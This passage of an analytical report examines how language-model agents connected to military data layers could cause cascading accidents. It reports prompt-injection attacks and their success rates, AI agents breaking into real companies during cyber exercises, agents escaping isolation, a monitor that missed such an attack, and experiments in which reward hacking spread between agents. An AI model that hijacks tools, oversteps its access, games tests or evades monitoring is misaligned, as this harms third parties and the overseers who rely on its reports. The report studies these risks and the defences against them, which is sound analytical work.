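| Points cut off from the largest group stop working | Poorly, because an isolated artillery battery can still fire |
| Points fail at random | Well for breakdowns, poorly for an enemy who chooses targets |
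| Faulty points stop working | Well for power cuts and jamming, poorly for wrong data |

The threshold is also sharp only for very large networks. In a small one, the same amount of damage can cause a collapse one time and not another.

The model is therefore most useful for a loss of service in the equipment underneath a data layer, especially if the servers need the communications network and the network's management software runs on those same servers. Removing either dependence would help. Later studies cited in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) found that weaker coupling can make the collapse gradual and that redundant connections between networks make them more robust. The second finding conflicts with Perrow's warning about backups, though the model leaves out the confusion that extra equipment can cause for its operators.

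### When some links help

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, reached a more favourable result by treating links as outlets for excess load. Their main simulation has two networks of 2,000 points each. Each point has three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network.

The simulation drops grains of sand, which represent load, on randomly chosen points. When the number of grains on a point reaches its number of links, the point topples and sends one grain along each link. This can overload its neighbours, which then topple too. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, so the networks don't fill up.

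As the share of points in one network with a link to the other rose from 0.1% to about 7.5% (roughly 150 of 2,000), the chance that more than half of that network toppled fell by about 70%. The chance rose again when more links were added.

The reason for the initial fall is that links divert load. If each point has z links within its own network, one toppling causes this many more at the next step, on average:

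- 1 − p / (1 + z) in the same network
- p / (1 + z) in the other network

With z = 3 and p = 0.075, the averages are about 0.981 and 0.019. This small diversion adds up over a long cascade. If none of the diverted load came back, activity in the original network after 100 steps would average 15% of its level without the links (0.981^100). The other network usually absorbs the extra load because most cascades are small.

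When two networks have too many links between them, more load returns and cascades spread more often from one network to the other. Each link also raises the capacity of the points it joins, so those points hold more load for a large cascade to release. The largest cascades across both networks grew with every increase in links, even while each network individually was becoming safer. Small cascades also became more common.

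Two connected networks can do best with different numbers of links between them. Brummitt and colleagues gave the points in one network three internal links and those in the other four. The lower-capacity network did best at p of about 0.05 and the higher-capacity one at about 0.3. A small headquarters connected to a large one might likewise do better with fewer links, because it would receive larger overloads than it sent.

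The model suits work that people can hand over, such as a queue of images waiting for analysts. A team with too many images can shorten its queue by sending some to another team. But with many such arrangements, a surge at one headquarters could overload several others. The value 0.075 comes from particular simulated networks, so nobody should use it to decide how many databases to connect.

Unlike load, wrong data stay with the system that passes them on. Sending a false position to a second system doesn't help the first, so if this were the only fault to guard against, the safest number of links would be zero.

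A chain of events dies out if each event causes fewer than one further event on average. Suppose every system that accepts a false position sends it to five others, and each of them rejects 90% of false positions. On average, 0.5 of the five accept it, so about two systems end up with the error, including the first. If they reject only 70%, the average is 1.5, and the error can keep spreading until there are no new systems left to reach. The quality of checks can therefore matter as much as the number of links. But checks between systems don't protect people who all read one shared record, because they receive the error at the same moment.

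### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow defines an accident as a failure that spreads and disrupts the wider system. Leveson and colleagues object that accidents can also happen when every part works correctly. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs unfolded during its descent and produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software followed its specification, treated the signals as a landing, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed because its designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

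This objection makes the problem larger for data systems. In both the closed airfield and the vanishing launcher examples, every program follows its specification, so an organisation that looks only for broken software would find nothing wrong. Searching for such interactions requires a hazard analysis of the whole system, which is different from testing each part.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

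Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable is hard to disprove. An accident supports it, and if none happens, a defender can say that not enough time has passed, or that the system was less complex or less tightly coupled than it seemed.

The phrase "over a long enough time" also covers very different levels of risk. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance over a century is about 1%. An accident is almost certain eventually in both cases, but most commanders would accept the second system and many would reject the first.

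Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's ratings with accident records. Perrow rates nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining is lower on his chart and has a long history of deadly accidents. Perrow could fairly reply that his theory covers only accidents caused by unexpected interactions, which he says are rare. But then total accident rates can't show whether his theory is right.

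Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit the low accident rates to training, attention to small problems and letting junior staff act. Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems were more loosely coupled than they appeared, and that the carriers were observed in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. Wartime commanders often have less freedom to wait, so a good record in exercises is limited evidence of how a connected force will perform in combat.

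People also disagree about which accidents count as "normal accidents." Perrow restricts the term to cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe. He excludes the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, but Scharre uses it as an example. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) supplements Perrow's account of Three Mile Island by arguing that staff there had gradually come to accept improvised workarounds as standard practice.

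Scharre also applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, and a Pentagon advisory board noted that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. By Perrow's later definition, an accident involving a known and neglected fault is a failure of management. Calling it a normal accident could excuse the people who should have fixed the fault. *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly argues that research using either Perrow's theory or its rival is too narrow for military software, and draws attention to how armed forces buy and develop it.

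A more modest version of the theory is easier to test. It predicts that as a force links more of its systems, a growing share of its incidents will involve faults in more than one system, and staff will take longer to find the causes of those incidents. Researchers could measure both if armed forces recorded faults and near misses in a common way. If neither changed after Maven arrived, that would count against the theory.

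### Who has applied it to military AI

Perrow's ideas were applied to military command long before language models existed. Bracken's essay *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* discusses tight coupling in warning systems and compares the danger to Europe in 1914, when mobilisation plans triggered one another faster than politicians could control them.

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the theory to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. He argues that an approval step limits the damage because a person can stop a faulty weapon after one mistaken shot. Without that step, the weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software might do the same. But in the first Patriot incident, a person approved the shot because they trusted the computer's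 wrong identification. An approval step provides slack only if the person has the time and information to disagree.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, extended the argument to AI in general. He says that many AI systems are hard to understand and act quickly, so people struggle to notice faults and to stop them in time. He adds that monitors and automatic shutdowns can make the whole system more complex, and that operators who trust them may take greater risks. Competition increases these risks in war, because each side wants to act faster and tries to deceive the other's systems.

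Maas also notes that the danger is lower when people act slowly on an AI system's output, because they have time to catch its errors. By that reasoning, a language model that summarises yesterday's cargo movements is much safer than one that drafts fire orders for officers who have a minute to review each, even if both make mistakes equally often.

Language models started out with plenty of this slack. According to a summary of *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, they were complex but had few connections to other systems until OpenAI let ChatGPT use plug-ins. Plug-ins were an early form of tool call, and a tool call can carry a model's mistake to another program before anyone has read it.

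*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to classify risks. It separates harms that follow a direct chain of causes from those that arise through feedback and interaction, and recommends different methods for managing each. It covers AI generally and doesn't examine any military system.

*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) comes closest to the subject of connected forces. Vuletić, of the University of Defence in Belgrade, argues that AI links separate military activities through shared data and leaves less time to correct mistakes. In one of his examples, software labels an unclear sensor reading as hostile movement. The label appears on shared displays, and commanders at several levels treat it as established before anyone considers other explanations. The mechanism is plausible, but Vuletić says his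 conclusions come from theory, not data.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) accepts that complexity and coupling can cause accidents, but says that anyone who applies this theory to a particular AI system has to describe the interactions involved. For Maven, that means naming the record, the systems that use it and the action that follows. None of these works describes such interactions for a language model connected to military databases, or measures how often faults pass between such systems.

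## What new kinds of interaction does a language model make possible?

A conventional link carries only what its designers defined. For example, the gateway between the Polish and American artillery networks accepts only fire missions with set fields. A language model accepts any text and can respond using any tool its developers have given it. This allows at least five kinds of interaction that a fixed interface would prevent or make much rarer. Most of the evidence for them comes from civilian systems and tests. Armed forces often keep faults in their systems classified, so outsiders can't tell how common these interactions are in military use.

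### Text that acts as an instruction

A well-built program keeps commands to a database separate from the data. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves gaps for values, a method called a parameterised query. If someone types a command into the gap for a unit's name, the database treats it as a name and searches for a unit called that.

A language model receives its instructions, the officer's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. Parameterised queries fixed the equivalent problem in databases, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for language models.

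This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a clerk writes in an airfield's record that deliveries should stop, meaning the fuel trucks due that week. An agent that opens the record to check the runway length could treat the remark as an order and cancel a shipment of medical supplies. A fixed link would have passed the remark on as text or left it out.

An attacker can also plant such text. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, calls this agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often it works. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent carried out an ordinary task while the attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or tool result. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action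 and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant looking for urgent emails marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But a real enemy can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

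Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that on a test from the company that ran the competition, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. None succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says another recent model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of this kind.

The competition used civilian settings such as shopping, healthcare and software development, so its success rates may not apply to Maven. But an enemy can write some of the documents, messages and social-media posts that reach Maven or NATO's version of it.

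### Permissions that were harmless apart

Administrators often grant permissions one at a time, and each can be reasonable on its own. For example, a planner needs to read squadrons' readiness records, and a liaison officer needs to post on a notice board shared with allies. An agent with both permissions could post secret readiness figures on the board while answering an ally's innocent question. Two conventional programs, one for each job, couldn't do this unless somebody had connected them.

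Suppose an agent can read ten systems and write to four of them. It can then carry information from one system to another by 36 routes (10 × 4, minus the four that lead back to the same system). Adding an eleventh system that it can both read and write to brings the total to 50, so an administrator who approves what looks like one connection gives the agent 14 more routes.

An officer with both permissions could also copy the figures, but would probably know why they were secret. An agent may also work for many people with different levels of access. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with few permissions can get it to use its own broader ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies in four allied countries, gives the example of a purchasing agent whose broad access lets an intruder approve payments.

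Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 such agents with a Google tool in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The agents had run about 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, an average of about 11 each, so staff may have tried many of them only briefly. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, users can build an agent without writing code, give it various data sources and share it with their team. If a shared agent keeps its builder's access, a colleague could use it to reach data they couldn't open themselves.

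Businesses have already had accidents involving the permissions given to AI agents. The founder of an AI company told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live database.

### A test that reached real companies

Tests of Anthropic's Claude models provide a much more detailed example of an agent combining ordinary services in a way nobody planned. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, and in September it published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident.

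All four incidents took place in exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude received a fictional scenario and instructions to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. The earliest incident dates from January 2026. Neither company noticed the connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models.

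In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It obtained passwords, other credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The agent in the earlier airfield example also confused two sites with similar names, but it could only look things up.

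Claude Mythos 5 reached a company it hadn't been looking for. It opened an email account with a free provider, registered with the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and published a malicious package there. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get into the company's database.

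In one of the other incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified its target as real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

A conventional test program with a fixed address would have reported an error when its target didn't answer. An agent looks for another way to reach its goal, so an unnoticed link can turn a test into a real attack.

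In its July report, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was simulated. In its September report, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

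The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because these models were told to attack and ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions. In a later simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

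Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. That incident involved unauthorised actions, but the institute knew about the link.

None of the four incidents involved a military system, but military exercises such as Scarlet Dragon also mix simulated and real equipment. If an agent's instructions described a simulation but its tools were still connected to the real artillery software, a practice order could reach a real gun crew. The agent's instructions would not prevent this, though the crew might question the order.

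### Caveats that a summary leaves out

A fixed translation, such as the STITCHES translation that dropped a radar's signature, loses the same information every time. A language model writes each summary from scratch, so it may include a warning in one summary and omit it from the next.

Suppose an analyst writes that an image from 3 March shows a probable missile launcher beside a wood, but that cloud makes the identification uncertain. A model shortens this to "launcher beside the wood." An officer who reads only the summary doesn't know that the image is old or that the identification is uncertain, so has less reason to ask for a new image. Old data reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

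Evidence on how often models do this is weaker than that on planted instructions. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to an Anthropic safety report, lists rates of dishonest summaries of coding work of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures are second-hand, and misreporting a programming job is different from omitting the date of an image, but the fourteenfold difference suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

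People drop caveats too. In its July report, for example, Anthropic said that Claude believed it was in a simulation, when the only evidence was that Claude had written this in its reasoning. In September, the company said it should have avoided such strong claims and had made them partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

US Transportation Command already uses language models to summarize diplomatic cables. If a country allows overflights until Friday and a summary omits the deadline, an aircraft could enter its airspace illegally on Saturday.

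### A report that returns as confirmation

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when a single report reaches them by several routes and looks like several independent ones. Suppose a language model agent reads a drone team's note about a launcher and includes it in a daily summary, which somebody saves. A week later, another agent finds both the note and the summary and tells an officer that two sources confirm the launcher's position.

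This can greatly increase the officer's confidence. Say the officer starts with a 20% belief that the launcher is there, and a report like this is four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 50%, a second independent report raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%. If the second report only summarizes the first, the probability should stay at 50%.

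Conventional links can also create duplicates, which is why Link 16 has a message for removing them. These copies usually have similar positions and times in fixed fields, so software can compare them. But a language model rewords a report and may combine it with others, which makes the copy much harder to recognise.

The Department of War says its new agents can generate after-action reports and turn images into memos. Officials also use models for formal documents. DefenseScoop (2026) describes one who told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, for a report due to Congress. Even if such a document is accurate and carefully checked, another agent could later cite it as an independent source unless a label shows where each fact came from.

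A related mistake occurred when Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the Claude incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitor treated another model's text as evidence about the outside world, even though nobody had stored that text as a report and retrieved it later.

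Asking a second agent for confirmation may not help if that agent reads the first agent's conclusions. The second agent should start from the original image or message, though two agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistake.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

A language model's behaviour depends partly on the text it receives, which can include examples of what other agents have done, so it may repeat what they did. With conventional programs, if one radar's software skips a step, the next radar still follows its own code.

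Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how reward hacking spreads in this way. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and recorded the design and predictions before each experiment.

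Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

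In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These results all come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
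| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the large effect of an accepted cheat appeared repeatedly. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of team members cheated although the shared file was empty. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty file and were not given the sentence. Agents can therefore treat an ordinary description of how a system works as permission to break its rules.

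Vaid gives two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may make agents treat cheating as allowed, and a teammate's cheat gives them working code to reuse. Both probably contribute, because agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled accepted, and most still copied it even when it was labelled rejected.

Cheating could carry over to a new task. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Losing information in a handover can therefore help keep a bad habit from spreading.

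Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

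The planted cheater did not cause all of the cheating. The 11% of agents that cheated amounts to about 21 of the 191 other agents in each network, but only six could see the planted agent's code. Seeing honest teammates fail can also push agents towards cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that saw an empty file.

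Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds. In teams, warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the model version and the task. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, every task was a programming problem, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the large networks.

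Agents have also spread harmful behaviour outside a designed experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through shared software, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received impossible tasks, as in Vaid's experiments.

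In a military version, a form might require two sources before a target goes to an officer. If one agent enters the same report twice and the software accepts it, other agents could find that entry and do the same. The form would still look complete but would no longer show that anyone had confirmed the target. Neither study tested military targeting, so their numbers don't predict how often this would happen.

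### What fixed safeguards can block

Ordinary software can close many of these paths. Engineers can limit an agent to typed actions, the preset changes that Palantir's ontology uses. If an agent's only action is to assign a battery to a validated target, a remark in an airfield record cannot make it cancel a medical shipment. Permission checks can keep secret figures out of an answer to an ally, and a person can reject a draft fire order.

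There is good evidence that safeguards of this kind work, though they leave gaps. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the Claude incidents, and that the cyber safeguards on a released model would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

| Interaction | What blocks much of it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Text read as an instruction | A short list of typed actions | The text changes a value in a permitted action, such as the target in a draft order |
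| Combined permissions | A check of the user's access at every tool call, and separate agents for secret data and shared boards | Each call passes its check, but the sequence causes harm |
| Lost caveats | Date, unit and confidence fields that the model can't edit | An officer reads the summary and never opens the record |
| Circular reporting | A label naming the original source, which software copies automatically | Someone pastes a summary into a new document without the label |
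| Spreading behaviour | Hidden tests before the system accepts any work | Agents copy rejected work that they can still see |

David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should fall to that person's level. Two software developers worked out this rule in an online discussion. It works well for an assistant that reads emails from strangers. Applied strictly to intelligence work, it would leave an agent that reads an enemy's documents with no permissions, because the enemy has none. The agent could still write a summary in a separate area for an analyst to check, but the analyst would have to do more of the work that the agent was meant to save.

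As in the first Patriot incident, human approval fails if the person can't see that something is wrong. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most successful attacks had to leave the agent's final answer looking normal. A log of tool calls might reveal the problem, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An officer with about a minute per decision could read only a small part of a log.

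The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that human oversight is not enough because people under time pressure trust automated advice too readily and grow tired of approval requests. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if its outputs inform safety-critical decisions. That would rule out many military uses, including some where an analyst has hours to check a summary against the original documents.

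Every day, US Army Cyber Command uses agents to search defence networks and reviews the agents' limits. Its commander told DefenseScoop that staff ask which risks a human should handle and which they can leave to an agent. They can require approval for obviously dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. Deciding is harder for routine actions that become dangerous only in a particular context, such as marking a message as read.

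## What weaknesses do systems share once they use one data layer and one model?

A common-mode failure happens when several parts fail at once because they all depend on the same thing. Safeguards such as a second report or an officer's approval work best when they are independent, so that whatever defeats one leaves the others intact. Connecting systems through one data layer and one language model can remove that independence, even if the safeguards still look separate.

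Suppose a headquarters can look up the positions of friendly troops in two ways, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a server they share, both are unavailable about 0.11% of the time (0.1% because of the server, plus 0.9% × 0.9% by coincidence), or more than nine hours a year. Adding a third method that uses the same server would still leave almost nine hours a year when none of them works.

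### Access to the Army's pooled data

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo calling it a "very high risk". Anduril had won the $100 million contract a few months earlier and had a prototype working within eight weeks. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or need, and the system did not log their actions.

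The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Many flaws that reviewers list turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach, but an intruder may need only one that works. Chiulli thought an enemy could gain lasting, undetected access. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, adds that Chiulli criticised a "rush" to add capabilities without proper oversight.

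Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which is compatible with the memo's figures because they concern other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them. None of the three denied that the early prototype had the faults. Garciga's wording is more cautious than Anduril's, since mitigating a vulnerability reduces the risk but may not remove the cause.

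Later that month Anduril reported that soldiers had fired 26 live artillery missions with the system in Colorado, and that it sent information in seconds that crews with older equipment sent with delays. This is evidence of the system's speed, but a firing exercise doesn't test access controls, such as whether a supply clerk can open an intelligence file.

Pooling data makes such a fault much more serious. Imagine ten offices, each with 100 staff and its own database. If one database stops checking permissions, its 100 users can see everything in it but still can't open the other nine. If the offices pool their data and the shared check fails, all 1,000 staff can open all ten databases, though each was meant to open only one.

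Pooling data can also expose secrets that no single record contains. A fuel delivery, a cancelled leave and a flight plan may each be routine, but together they may reveal an operation. A person would need time and some luck to find all three. An agent with the same permissions could search the whole pool in minutes, so a faulty access check matters more once a language model is connected to the data layer.

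Missing logs also make recovery harder. After a break-in at a separate database, its owner has to check only that database. But if an intruder had access to a shared layer and nobody recorded their changes, staff have reason to doubt every record in it.

By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning the software afterwards, and Army Cyber Command has assessed its defences during tests. The Army has also excluded companies that couldn't meet its security requirements.

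These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software. The article has much less about the other two complaints, so it is harder to judge whether users now see only what their clearance allows and whether logs record what they open. The login design also involves a tradeoff between security and ease of use. An earlier version made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the companies redesign it so that soldiers log in once and other security controls run in the background. Soldiers are more likely to use a tablet with this design, but if an enemy captures an unlocked one, only the background controls protect the data.

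The Army has not slowed down. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an official argues that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast. Chiulli objected to adding software without oversight. An army can add that oversight without stopping the programme if the reviewers can keep up with updates from 60 companies.

### When the Pentagon removed Claude

A shared layer can also fail when a supplier becomes unavailable. In February 2026 Claude, deployed through Palantir, was the only language model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available only on unclassified systems. Every language function in Maven therefore depended on one company's product and that company's contract with the Pentagon.

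The two sides were renegotiating that contract. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had accepted restrictions on these uses in earlier terms and now wanted to remove them. Officials said that settling individual uses with a supplier was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed or ignored instructions, according to Fortune (2026).

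On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. He allowed Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months during the transition. The formal designation followed in early March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth's announcement had barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

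American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael explained that integrating a model into a classified system takes a lot of work, so engineers can't just switch on another one.

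Three days later a Marine Corps colonel, Arlon Smith, said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, quote him citing the department's guidance, so the Corps was following the order rather than making its own judgement of the model.

The deadline then moved from 27 August, when Hegseth's six months would have ended, to 2 September under a memo of 6 March. A second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), again allowed 180 days. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's view that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

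Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations in court, each made under a different law. On 27 August federal district judge Rita Lin ruled that one was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling didn't require it to keep Claude. The other case was before an appeals court in Washington. In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

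The migration appears to have finished roughly on schedule. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. He named as replacements models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own computers (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Application developers choose among them.

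It is much less clear what the change disrupted. MeriTalk reported that Michael had predicted an easy transition, and in September he said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But Michael's department ordered the change and Sankar's company sells the platform that had to adapt to it, and neither gave error rates or said how much time staff lost. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who relied on Claude would take much longer than removing it. Senior officials would find it hard to see that time, because it is spread across many people who each spend hours rewriting instructions that used to work.

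A change of model also alters every function built on it. For example, if a Maven Logic function sorts incoming reports by urgency, a new model may mark "possible movement near the bridge" as routine where the old one marked it urgent. If 50 headquarters use the function, the threshold shifts for all of them on the same day, with no error message. Differences between models can be large, as they were in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Before switching, staff can look for such shifts by running both models on the same old reports and comparing the answers.

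The Pentagon had months to stop using Claude, and the military could keep using it in the meantime. If someone had discovered a dangerous flaw in the model during a battle, the military would have had no such notice. Having several models on classified networks should make such a flaw much easier to handle, at least for functions that staff have already tested with a second model.

Dependence on the underlying platforms has grown over the same period. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* reports that the Marine Corps now requires units to use an application inside Maven for their situation reports, and that the Pentagon plans to bring command software onto "a single pane of glass". The Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data baseline as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Users can now choose a different model from a list, but replacing the layer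 that holds the mappings, permissions and links would be a far bigger job.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

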